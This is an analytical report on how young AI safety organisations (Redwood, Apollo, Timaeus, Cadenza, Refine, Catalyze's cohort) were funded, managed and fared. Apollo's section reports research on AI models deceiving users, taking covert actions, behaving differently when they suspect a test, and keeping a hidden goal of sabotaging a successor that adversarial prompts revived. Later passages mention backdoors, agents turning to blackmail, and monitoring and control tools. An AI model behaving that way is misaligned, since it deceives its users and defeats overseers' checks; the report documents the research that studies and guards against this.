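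Shlegeris suspects that Redwood would have gone much better if Ethan Perez or Rohin Shah, both of whom it tried to recruit, had joined. Perez might have pushed the team to publish smaller projects sooner. Greenblatt was less sure, because Shlegeris was picturing Perez with everything Perez has learned since. To help Redwood in 2022, Perez would have needed strong opinions about research and to be right about the ones that mattered.

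Conjecture's problems are harder to explain by inexperience alone, because Alfour had already managed more people than the company employed. Omega still thought the company grew too fast. The need for money explains some of what Conjecture did. According to Omega, it tried to raise a second round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, mostly failed, and turned further towards ordinary venture capital, which made having a product to sell more important. Redwood's founders had plenty of money, and the pressure on them came from competing for people and prestige.

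### Patience or money

Redwood's story seems at first to support patience with young founders. Its leaders made serious mistakes, learned from them and went on to do research they are proud of. They also did this without following Omega's main advice, since Shlegeris and Greenblatt, rather than a newly recruited senior researcher, led the new programme when it began.

But very few young founders could have afforded to learn this way. Hobbhahn's smaller starter package would have paid for six months. After six months, in late 2021, Redwood's leaders believed their first project had succeeded, and a funder who believed them would have renewed the grant. By eighteen months they had lost faith in both programmes, and a sensible funder might well have closed the laboratory. The first paper from the new programme came after about two and a half years.

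Redwood had received about $14 million for its own work by early 2023. At the top of Hobbhahn's cost range, this would have paid for more than nine teams of five for a year. Nobody knows whether any of those teams would have done as well as Redwood eventually did, but a funder deciding how patient to be with a young laboratory has to make that comparison.

The money helped the recovery only indirectly, by giving Shlegeris and Greenblatt about two years to become better researchers. The new research began when Redwood was close to its smallest. A much smaller group could have given them the same two years at a fraction of the cost, and Shlegeris himself advises working out what an organisation is for before hiring many people. Even in 2025 he did not feel secure about funding, and he hesitated to spend $1 million on a dataset because it was a substantial share of Redwood's money.

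Conjecture's case cannot settle the question, because Omega reviewed the laboratory only about a year and a half after it was founded. At the same age, Redwood was between research programmes and losing staff, and its later success was not obvious to anyone. Both reviews came too early to show whether either laboratory would recover.

Redwood's later work offers some evidence for a less wasteful way of being patient with junior people. A follow-up to the first paper took 16 or 17 months, about four times as long as the original. Shlegeris blames divided attention, his own poor early version of the experiment, and the inexperience of many of the people involved. Those inexperienced people made their early mistakes on one slow project, under two people who had already made their own. Many of them stayed, and Shlegeris says they have become much better and now do productive research at Redwood.

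## Apollo Research, founded in 2023 and since established

Lee Sharkey had been a research engineer at Conjecture, where he looked for ways to separate the overlapping concepts inside a neural network, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. At the end of May 2023, he and Marius Hobbhahn launched Apollo Research in London with a team of eight and enough money for about a year. By 2026 Apollo had around forty staff, Manifund reports, and it has tested models for several leading AI companies. It is one of the clearest successes among safety groups started by young researchers.

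### Two researchers and an experienced manager

Hobbhahn was 27 when Prospect's *Can we make AI safe* profiled him that November. He was still writing up a doctorate in machine learning when he became chief executive, and his CV lists only one earlier job, a part-time fellowship at the research group Epoch. He had also been a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger. Sharkey also had a research background, and both had published work that the regrantor Tristan Hume said had contributed significantly to Anthropic's interpretability research.

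The third leader, chief operating officer Chris Akin, had quite a different background. He had spent more than 15 years helping start-ups grow and had built teams of over 75 people, according to *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo Research's 2023 application to Manifund. Many of the researchers had already worked together, and several had supervised others.

Neel Nanda has doubts about interpretability groups without a highly experienced co-founder. Whether Apollo is an exception depends on what counts as experience, because Akin's was in running companies rather than in AI safety. Apollo's work outside interpretability also matters, since interpretability was the part that went worst.

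### The first agenda and the first money

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to detect deceptive alignment, in which an AI system seems to share its developers' goals while hiding different ones. One team would build behavioural evaluations. It would first test for the component abilities of deception, giving the model plenty of help, then test for deception as a whole with less and less help. The other team would develop new interpretability methods. The founders expected sufficiently capable models to fool any purely behavioural test, so they hoped eventually to combine the two approaches.

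Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. By that summer, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about $500,000 and smaller donors less than $200,000 in total. Another $335,000 in regrants followed, bringing Apollo's 2023 total to roughly $2.5 million, about a quarter of what Redwood received in its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a further $2,178,700 given later.

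Within a week of the launch, Apollo's founders raised their estimate of how much more funding they could use from $4–6 million to $7–10 million. They estimated that each researcher would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including computing and overheads, which is within the range Hobbhahn later proposed for new groups. Marcus Abramovitch, another regrantor, found this expensive per person but would still much rather see someone work at Apollo than alone.

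### Who did the supervising

Hobbhahn had no boss, but several people and institutions between them did parts of a boss's job.

Rethink Priorities, an established charity, was Apollo's fiscal sponsor, or legal host. The founders expected Apollo to leave this arrangement within 6 to 12 months. In December 2024 they planned to leave the following quarter, and in January 2026 they announced that Apollo was leaving to become a company. A funder who expects a new group to run its own legal affairs within a year may be too optimistic, even when the group has an experienced operations chief.

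From September 2023 Apollo also worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office it shared with other small research groups and training programmes. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Hobbhahn credits the office with useful conversations over meals, several research collaborations and help with practical matters such as food and equipment. He sat on LISA's advisory board, so he was not neutral, but the benefits he describes are modest and believable.

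Advice on the research itself was less organised. For the first nine months the founders talked regularly to experts but had no official advisers. In its first annual review, Apollo Research (2024) called this a mistake and said that people with a defined role would have given better and more detailed feedback. By April 2024 the founders were meeting regularly with three advisers: Tom McGrath, Owain Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo.

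Clients also provided a check on Apollo's work. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) contracted Apollo to help build tests for deceptive abilities, and OpenAI had it look for weaknesses in a service that lets customers retrain models. A client can tell whether a test arrives on time and works, and can refuse to hire the group again, but is less able to judge whether the group has chosen the right problem. A company may also prefer tests that its own models pass.

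### What the founders got wrong

The evaluations team had an outside audience almost from the start. For the first UK AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, it built a demonstration of a language model strategically deceiving its user under pressure. The interpretability team shared nothing for six months, because the founders feared that publishing would help others build more capable AI. They later said that going without feedback had done more harm than they expected, though they were unsure whether the decision had been wrong given what they knew at the time.

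During that time the interpretability team was trying to invent both a new theory of neural networks and a method based on it in about nine months. The researchers could not easily check the parts separately, so it took them a long time to learn whether the theory and method worked together. They also moved to large models before they had enough evidence from small ones. The results were mostly negative, although Apollo still thinks the theory is useful.

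Another project aimed to show, from start to finish, how ordinary training could make a model deceptively aligned. It was far bigger than the founders had expected, so they cut it down to one small part. Hobbhahn had told independent researchers to have a senior person check the scope of their projects, but his own group spent most of a year with nobody officially responsible for doing so.

Several regrantors had worried more about hiring. Hubinger and Anton Makiievskyi both thought Apollo might be growing too fast, though Makiievskyi admitted he had no idea how to judge it. The founders had written at launch that it would be wise to spend a few months consolidating. Soon afterwards they told the regrantors that growing too slowly was the bigger risk, because they had enough managers, the team already worked well together and they could always pause after one round of hiring. They also said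 they were limited only by how many experiments they could run, and would not be trying to grow if they were short of ideas.

That last argument was wrong for much of the interpretability work, because more staff would have run more experiments on an idea that mostly failed. But Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months and, by its own account, avoided the trouble that followed Redwood's expansion. Its leaders credit the processes they had set up beforehand, which usually let new staff contribute within a week or two.

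A shortage of money may also have helped Apollo. In 2023 the founders thought they could productively spend $5–7 million in their first year, but they raised far less. With $7 million, they might have hired many more people for the interpretability project before finding out that it wasn't working. Still, the founders reasonably see the shortage as a serious problem. It took up much of the leaders' time, and some strong candidates took jobs in industry because Apollo could not match their expected salaries or make firm offers quickly.

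In their *18-month update* (2024), Apollo Research's leaders reported that they had solved most of these problems by sharing work earlier, narrowing projects and holding regular calls with advisers. Fundraising still took time away from research and management. The leaders wrote both reports and used them to ask for donations, so the reports are a better guide to research mistakes than to what it was like to work there.

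### A study with OpenAI

Hubinger had also worried that a small laboratory would struggle to get access to the most advanced models. By late 2024 OpenAI was letting Apollo test its o1 model before release, and in September 2025 the two published a joint study that Apollo could hardly have done alone.

They studied "covert actions", which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, they then tested the models in 26 setups covering more than 180 environments, well beyond the situations used in training.

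| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both models took covert actions about thirty times less often after training, but some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the training made them do so more explicitly. Covert actions rose when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and fell when they added them. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor. The training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back.

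OpenAI co-authored the paper and made the models that received the training, which is a reason for caution about the headline figures. But the two organisations also published the evidence that weakens their result, so the partnership did not stop Apollo from reporting unfavourable findings.

### From charity project to company

Apollo has lasted more than three years with paid staff, long enough to call it durable. It has also changed a great deal.

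| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 at launch | 15 in May, with five more hires by December | About 40 |
| Legal form | Project of a charity | Project of a charity, with a new US non-profit alongside | Public benefit corporation |
| Money | Grants | Grants, plus contracts with governments and AI companies | Investment, commercial work and some grants |

Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January its conversion to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The venture capital firm 50Y led the first round of investment. Apollo did not disclose the amount, but Manifund estimated it at about $20 million. The new company bought intellectual property from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer. Apollo had not yet decided what the non-profit would do next.

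The conversion should not have surprised donors, because the founders told Manifund in 2023 that they planned to become a public benefit corporation within a year. But they also wrote in *Announcing Apollo Research* that ideally philanthropic or public money would fund everything, because selling safety services could give them the wrong incentives. Their main safeguard is to reserve two seats on a future six-member board for independent "mission directors", who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. At the time of the conversion the board had three members, and the only mission director was Kokotajlo, one of the original advisers. The other two could presumably outvote him, since the conversion announcement mentions no veto.

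Apollo now sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents and blocks harmful actions. Selling it gives Apollo some of the market feedback that safety non-profits lack, though customers will notice much more easily whether Watcher stops an agent leaking passwords than whether it would catch a scheming model.

Little remains of Apollo's original interpretability agenda. In December 2024 its leaders hoped to make Apollo the main centre for interpretability outside the big AI companies and were looking for a large funder. By mid-2025 Sharkey had moved to the company Goodfire, where his team works on the method he had been developing at Apollo. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes research on scheming, monitoring and governance, but no separate interpretability team. Because Apollo started with two agendas, it could lose one of them, along with a founder, and carry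 on, although having two may have looked unfocused for eight people.

AI companies continue to give Apollo access to their models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other groups to assess models from inside the company, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Six Apollo evaluators will spend four months there and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. In February Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Apollo's *Scheming research* page.

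### How far the case generalises

Apollo is in this comparison because it succeeded, so its record can't show how often such groups fail. Some of the enthusiasm for it came before that success. In 2023 Abramovitch wrote that he would bet on Apollo outperforming most grants per dollar within two years, though he admitted this would be hard to measure. We can't learn much from his prediction without knowing how the other groups that regrantors praised as warmly turned out.

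The founders had advantages that few junior researchers could copy. A leading AI company was already using their research, Hobbhahn's former mentor had a grant budget, and Akin knew how to run a growing organisation. They were also lucky with their timing, because Apollo began testing models for deception about five months before the British government held an international summit on AI safety and created an institute that needed such tests. If the same eight people had worked only on interpretability, they would have reached their first anniversary with mostly negative results and probably no clients.

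## Timaeus and Cadenza Labs, two junior-led groups singled out in advance

The early praise for Apollo would be easier to judge if somebody had named several young groups at once, so that we could check all of them. Hobbhahn did this on a small scale in September 2023, when he named Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory and Kaarel Hänni's on discovering latent knowledge in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He called both "fairly junior in traditional terms" and wrote that he would give them $500,000 or more for a year if he had that much to give. Hoogland's project became Timaeus the following month. Hänni was research lead at Cadenza Labs, which had until recently called itself NotodAI.

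Both groups already had backers when Hobbhahn picked them. Four Manifund regrantors had backed Hoogland's project in August, and the Long-Term Future Fund had been paying for Cadenza's work since April. He also thought the groups' real agendas were probably many months ahead of anything they had published, so he was relying partly on things outsiders could not see. But neither group had much to show yet, so he picked them without the benefit of hindsight.

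### The shape of a network's loss

A neural network's loss measures how badly the network performs its training task, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights. Many different settings make a network behave identically, so the low ground includes broad valleys as well as narrow pits. Singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics, relates the shape of this low ground to how the network will handle new data.

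Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, written λ. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a funding proposal from mid-2024, describes it as a measure of how much the weights must change before the model's behaviour changes meaningfully. A low λ means a broad valley and, in this sense, a simple solution. For an idealised learner that has seen n examples, each solution with average loss L has a score of roughly

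F ≈ nL + λ log n

and the learner prefers the lowest score. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another, but a λ that is 10 higher. After 1,000 examples, its better fit is worth 10 points and its complexity costs 69, so the learner prefers the simple solution. After 10,000 examples the better fit is worth 100 and the complexity costs 92, so the learner switches. Hoogland and his colleagues look for such switches during training and try to work out what has changed inside the network, an approach they call developmental interpretability.

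This matters for safety because two models can get the same score on a test for different reasons. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland said the theory might help researchers tell when a test will predict a model's behaviour in real use. But developers do not train networks in the idealised way the formula assumes. Timaeus began without knowing whether anyone could estimate the theory's main quantities at a useful scale, or whether its predictions held for realistic models.

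One of its main early results came from a language model with 3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers estimated λ separately for each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. The estimates tracked the heads as they developed different functions during training. Estimates on particular kinds of text showed that some of the heads that continue repeated patterns had partly specialised in computer code. On a given dataset, every head's estimate rose and then fell. In other experiments, λ fell substantially at stages when the loss barely moved, so it can reveal changes that are hard to see in the loss alone.

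These are Timaeus's own summaries, from a fundraising appeal. Adam Gleave, who had donated to the group and informally advised it about once a month, was impressed by how well it had carried out its plans. He said he didn't understand singular learning theory well enough to judge whether the approach would work, and he was sceptical because other elegant theories of neural networks had turned out to explain little. He expected the team to notice and move on if it reached a dead end.

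Others have taken up parts of the agenda. Gleave credited Timaeus with popularising the study of how networks change during training, and pointed to EleutherAI's interpretability team, which had begun similar research. Hoogland later reported that someone outside the group had used a tool closely related to λ to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers work in the area.

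### Looking for truth without labels

Hänni's agenda started from a different problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that we have no sure way to recover something an AI system knows and we don't. If we ask, the system may repeat a popular mistake or lie. Researchers can instead train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones. But people normally have to label the statements first, which they can't do when they don't know the answers.

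Cadenza worked on a way round this called contrast-consistent search. A researcher takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with each answer. A probe reads the activations for both versions and gives each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training then tries to make this sum small:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one, and the second is small when the probe strongly favours one answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The researcher never supplies a correct answer, but the formula doesn't refer to truth either, so a probe can do equally well by tracking any other difference between the two versions.

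Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this in December 2023, three months after Hobbhahn's prediction. When they added one of two random words to each prompt, the probes often learned to detect the word instead of the answer. The word should cancel out because it appears in both versions, but a model may also represent combinations of features, such as a certain word with a certain answer, and these do not cancel.

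Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed a remedy. They averaged the activations of each pair, which removes most of the difference between the answers but leaves the distracting word, and sorted the averages into clusters. They then rescaled the activations separately within each cluster and trained the probe as usual. They tested this on film reviews with the language model Mistral-7B, fitting 50 probes in each experiment. One version added random words, and another inserted the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice. Guessing would be right half the time.

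| Distraction | Probe | Accuracy before | Accuracy with clustering | Accuracy of a probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Contrast-consistent search | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | Simpler probe using the largest difference between pairs | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | Contrast-consistent search | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Simpler probe using the largest difference between pairs | 68% | 69% | 85% |

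The method recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. Laurito and colleagues also found the original problem less severe than Farquhar's group had, and could not reproduce one of that group's experiments on any of the three models they tried. But clustering barely changed the results when the prompt told the model to answer as a careful professor would. Laurito and colleagues describe this as a critical limitation, because a probe may find an imagined character's beliefs rather than the model's own knowledge. This matters a great deal for alignment because a deceptive model may also be playing a character.

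Other researchers are still working on the wider problem, mostly with other methods. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then compared ways of discovering the word. At the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney and Africa (*Did you lie?*, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of which read activations. On models told to lie, all four worked better as the models became more capable, but Cooney and Africa still concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) challenges the whole aim on formal grounds. An impossibility proof would presumably rule out a guarantee of honesty but leave room for methods that usually work. Even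 so, Hänni's agenda was clearly harder than it looked in 2023.

### A professor and steady money

The groups were in very different positions in the autumn of 2023.

| | Timaeus | Cadenza Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | Four people, including a professor | Four former MATS fellows |
| Early money | $144,650 through Manifund, then $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-Term Future Fund grant, which ended in September, then $7,710 through Manifund |
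| Research so far | A published agenda, a summit and a lecture series | Two blog posts, a software library and several drafts |

The professor was Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who had published dozens of articles. In their first proposal on Manifund, the founders credit him with first suggesting developmental interpretability. Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had explained the theory's possible value to alignment researchers, and the team had run a summit for about 40 people in person and 140 online. Hänni attended the summit. Timaeus launched with Murfet as research director. He was a senior author on many of its papers and later gave up a tenured post to work on applying the theory to alignment.

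Timaeus is therefore a junior-led group only in a limited sense. Hoogland was executive director, and he seems to have done much of the work of turning a professor's idea into an organisation. The arrangement is close to what Kidd recommended in 2025, which was to pair an organiser with a strong researcher. Murfet was new to alignment, but he could tell whether the mathematics was right, and few junior founders have anyone who can do that for their whole agenda.

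Timaeus also kept raising money, sometimes only just in time. By mid-2024 it had raised $800,000 since its launch, enough to last until 1 January 2025, and had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff. It asked donors on Manifund for another $670,000 and received $80,680, or 12%. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two Open Philanthropy grants in January 2025, totalling $1,557,000. Manifund lists grants of $2 million and $1.5 million that year, the smaller of which is probably the January money. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the coming year, and that its methods now worked on models with billions of parameters.

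The donations did not produce the research that Timaeus had promised in its proposal. Hoogland (2026) gave donors a frank account of the four projects. The team never attempted the jailbreaking project and did not build the backdoor detector. It worked for some time on a new kind of evaluation but never published it, because other researchers had independently reached some of the key ideas. Some of the other ideas went into a later paper funded by the UK AI Security Institute. The fourth project produced a position paper and research that continues today. Hoogland blamed a shortfall in donations and changes in priorities. A strict funder might have counted this as failure, but Timaeus had other funders and could follow the more promising results.

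Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus merged with researchers from the Institute's alignment team in June 2026 to form Resolution. Hoogland is a co-founder of Resolution. Timaeus lasted about two years and eight months on its own, slightly short of the three years needed to count as a durable organisation, though its people and research continue. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, but does not currently plan to take on researchers who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders admit that this may reduce opportunities for such researchers.

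### Cadenza after its first grant

Cadenza had none of this security. When it asked for donations on Manifund in autumn 2023, its grant had just ended and it did not know when the Long-Term Future Fund would answer its new application. It wanted at least enough to pay four people for three months, which would have cost about $100,000 at the bottom of Hobbhahn's range for new groups. The eight donations on its Manifund page add up to less than 8% of that.

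In the appeal, the group also acknowledged that it had received no substantial feedback on its agenda and that engineering and experiments were taking longer than planned. Its members had worked with EleutherAI on the software library for finding latent knowledge, but EleutherAI had since moved towards probes that use labels, and Cadenza was continuing with its own copy of the code. Cadenza's agenda covered three broad areas, from the basic units of a network's computation to the nature of language models' thinking. The group also had a side project on systems that learn by trial and error, a literature survey and several students to mentor. A research lead with a few years' experience might have told a group of four to drop most of this work.

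But since April they had been asking whether their probes measured what they were supposed to, which was the weakness that Farquhar's group exposed in December. They had hoped to publish a paper on fixing the method by the end of 2023, and Laurito and colleagues published one in July 2024. Academic institutions, including a German research centre and doctoral programmes in Britain and France, provided much of the paper's support, and the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund paid for part of it. Hänni, the last author, listed Caltech as his affiliation, while three of the others listed Cadenza. It is unclear whether Cadenza had paid staff in late 2026, so we should count it neither as a durable organisation nor as one that closed.

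### How much the prediction proves

If we count the merger as success, at least one of Hobbhahn's two choices did well, but this is weak evidence that he could recognise promise. If one in five comparable groups would have done as well as Timaeus, somebody choosing two at random would pick at least one such group 36% of the time. If only one in ten would have done as well, the chance is still 19%.

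Like Manifund's 53-fold return, the merger is better evidence of funders' confidence than of progress on alignment. Resolution's founders write that all their research bets could fail, and that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers build the largest models. Hänni may have made contributions that his group's success or failure doesn't measure. He and Hobbhahn were both authors of a 2024 interpretability paper on the loss landscape, a subject close to Hoogland's.

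We also can't tell from these two groups whether Cadenza did less well because of its agenda, its management or its lack of money, since Timaeus had the professor, the regrantors and the better-established theory all at once. More money could have given Cadenza time to change direction after Farquhar's criticism, or paid for another year of improving probes that could not tell a model's beliefs from a character's.

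Hobbhahn was in effect proposing to give both groups $500,000 and see what happened, but nobody tried this. Timaeus raised more than that in 2023 without him, so the money would have made much more difference to Cadenza, where it could have paid five people for a year.

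## Refine, Catalyze Impact and Coordinal, or what incubators have produced

Hobbhahn picked two groups that already had a team and an agenda. Incubators work with people at an earlier stage, who may have only an idea, and try to give them the advice, co-founders and initial funding they lack. Two programmes have published enough for outsiders to judge more than their best results. They are Refine, which Conjecture hosted in 2022, and the first programme of Catalyze Impact, a non-profit incubator, which ran in the winter of 2024/25.

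### Refine's five newcomers

Adam Shimi, the former independent researcher whom Hubinger had mentored, ran Refine after joining Conjecture. He thought none of the existing approaches to alignment would solve the whole problem, and that the little mentoring available drew newcomers into those approaches. Refine therefore paid people to develop their own agendas. It covered only conceptual research, meaning work on what the alignment problem consists of and which ideas might solve it.

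The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Refine, which ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then at Conjecture's London offices. Shimi chose five people. According to Conjecture, two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. All five got housing, travel and a stipend advertised at about $3,000 a month. For five people over three months, the stipends would have come to about $45,000, less than the $60,000 the same fund had given Shimi for a year alone.

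The participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to reason about alignment. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, wrote them up and got feedback. Shimi was the only mentor. He hoped that a generalist could see what was good in an unfamiliar idea without pulling its author towards a favourite agenda. Having a single mentor also saved time for established researchers, five of whom agreed to judge at least some of the output at the end.

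Shimi had wanted researchers with radically different agendas, and that November, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he scored the programme at zero out of five by that standard. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were fairly close to established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

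All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than whatever they would otherwise have done. They had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Ruben Bloom (2022), in *Refine*, lists several, including one by Chin Ze Shen on treating AI safety like engineering safety and one by Paul Bricman on tying AI systems' internal representations to human ones. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, but other researchers were critical, and some participants had already been working on the problem.

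Shimi attributed the failure partly to how he chose participants. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, where he wasn't going to find linguists or sociologists. He also later decided that he should have selected much harder for four traits: wanting to start conceptual work immediately, coping with the emotional and financial strain of working independently, generating ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most participants did well on these overall, but each was weak on at least one. Shimi could hardly have judged independence from applications, though, if employers can't judge it from a three-month fellowship.

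He also came to think the teaching should have started with a quick tour of existing work and exercises in finding holes in it. Instead, participants mostly discussed a few of his own ideas about research and got comments on theirs. Because they lacked that background, he spent much of his time as a mentor translating their ideas into terms relevant to alignment.

Zero out of five is weak evidence against Refine. If each participant had a one-in-five chance of developing a radically new agenda, all five would fail about a third of the time. Shimi also scored them within weeks of the programme's end, and an agenda can take years to develop. One of the five, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, helped interest alignment researchers in the theory behind Timaeus, which launched a year after Refine finished. It is unclear whether Refine had anything to do with this.

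Refine ran only one cohort. Shimi thought that properly pursuing his goal of training people to find new agendas would take more effort, that MATS and other programmes were now training conceptual researchers well, and that his own research at Conjecture was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal itself, because it left the hardest questions to the next generation and he had a plan for tackling them himself. A commenter pointed out that Refine, unlike MATS, had left its participants without mentors of their own. Shimi expected MATS to adopt some of his ideas but not necessarily to recruit people from very different fields. Refine had a single mentor, so it could not easily continue once he preferred to do research.

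### How Catalyze made founders

Catalyze Impact also planned at first to support independent researchers, by helping them find money, mentors and peers and by acting as their formal employer. By late 2023 its founders had decided to help people start organisations instead because, like Hobbhahn, they thought there were too few jobs.

Catalyze Impact's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* proposed a three-month programme for up to 20 people, at a cost of $635,000. Ryan Kidd of MATS, an unpaid adviser, gave the team enough money for about three months. He was concerned that Alexandra Bos, who had started Catalyze, and Kay Kozaronek, a co-founder of Cadenza Labs, had little experience of founding or growing organisations. The third member of the team, Gábor Szórád, had 15 years' experience in operations and business. Kidd also worried that the field might not yet have enough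 strong researchers to produce many viable organisations, and recommended a small trial first.

By mid-2024 they had raised about $130,000 for a reduced version. Catalyze Impact says more than 200 people applied. Its call for applicants, *AI safety incubation program applications open*, describes two phases. In November and December, participants worked on trial projects online to see who might make a good co-founder. Those who wanted to continue, and whom Catalyze judged suitable, spent January in London building their organisations, with access to mentors and a stipend if they asked for one.

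Founders could then seek money from a network of donors. According to Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network*, these donors either choose projects themselves or defer to expert regrantors, and each round includes three to six proposals. Catalyze suggests that $50,000 to $300,000 is enough to launch a new organisation.

### The eleven organisations

After the programme, Catalyze Impact introduced all eleven participating organisations and described their plans, their founders' backgrounds and the funding they wanted. In the table, "not established" means that an organisation may be operating or may have closed.

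| Organisation and purpose | Founders' experience | Funding | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human: safeguards for AI agents | Risk management and software; one had run a company | Sought $400,000; found at least $15,000 | Finished a first paper and planned more; not established |
| Stealth project: automating alignment research | Independent alignment researcher, former data scientist and founder | Sought $400,000; see Coordinal below | Became part of Coordinal, now dormant |
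| Lyra Research: automating alignment research | Academic machine learning, start-up engineering and MATS | Sought $100,000; see Coordinal below | Became part of Coordinal, now dormant |
| TamperSec: hardware that detects tampering with AI chips | Ten years in product development | Sought up to $2 million; had several backers, sums not given | Not established |
| Netholabs: brain recordings for emulating whole brains | Not described, beyond managing grants | Sought investors, sum not given | Not established |
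| More Light: protecting whistleblowers at AI companies | AI governance and direct experience of threats | Sought about $700,000; amount found not established | Not established |
| Luthien: tools for controlling untrusted AI systems | More than ten years in machine learning engineering | Sought $500,000; found about $187,000 | Became a company; founder has a new project; not established |
| Live Theory: research methods that adapt to context | Not described | Sought $100,000–500,000; amount found not established | Not established |
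| Anchor Research: testing AI agents over days or weeks | AI safety research | Sought $50,000–200,000; amount found not established | Not established |
| Aintelope: alignment based on brain mechanisms | Team ranging from neuroscience to computer science | Sought $475,000; amount found not established | Not established |
| AI Leadership Collective: fellowships for AI company staff | Two decades of combined industry experience | Sought $264,000 for six months; later found seed money, sum not given | One founder described a new communications project; not established |

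Of the eleven entries, two merged and then stopped operating, nine are unresolved, and none is confirmed as still operating, so the survival rate could be anything from zero to 82%. A funder cannot use such a wide range to judge whether new organisations meet the 28% or 50% thresholds calculated earlier. Organisations founded during the programme will not reach the three-year test of durability until about the start of 2028.

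At least two groups changed direction. Cecilia Callas of the AI Leadership Collective later described getting seed money for a project to communicate about AI safety, whereas she and her co-founder had planned fellowships.

Jai Dhyani, who had worked at Meta and Amazon, founded Luthien to turn Redwood's research on controlling AI systems into tools companies could use. Luthien told donors that $150,000 of its money was a one-time grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. In early 2026 it became a public benefit corporation so that it could join an accelerator open only to for-profit companies. It also complained that grants arrived more slowly than its market was changing and that the American tax authorities had still not settled its charitable status. Dhyani has since started another project, Separatrix, which has received about $205,000 in donations, according to his Manifund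 profile. *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs* calls Luthien's platform his previous project but credits it with inspiring much of the new agenda.

Wiser Human is harder to classify. It raised far less than Luthien, but it completed a study in 2025 and spent the study's entire budget on computing, mainly for 60,000 tests. Wiser Human's *Expression of Interest* explains that the work adapted methods for dealing with insider threats in companies to steer AI agents away from strategies such as blackmail. Francesca Gomez, its co-founder, notes having previously run a company that helped start-ups assess their ethics and compliance. In 2026 Gomez led a team in a separate governance programme, where Schwab, Gomez and colleagues wrote *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, which proposes criteria for escalating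 AI incidents. Gomez's later work does not show whether Wiser Human is still operating.

### What we learn from a whole cohort

Even with so many gaps, a full list is better evidence than a selection of successes, because three successes could come from three attempts or from thirty. Catalyze named all eleven organisations before anyone knew how they would turn out, so any that fail will remain in the count. Somebody could contact every founder in 2028 and calculate the survival rate.

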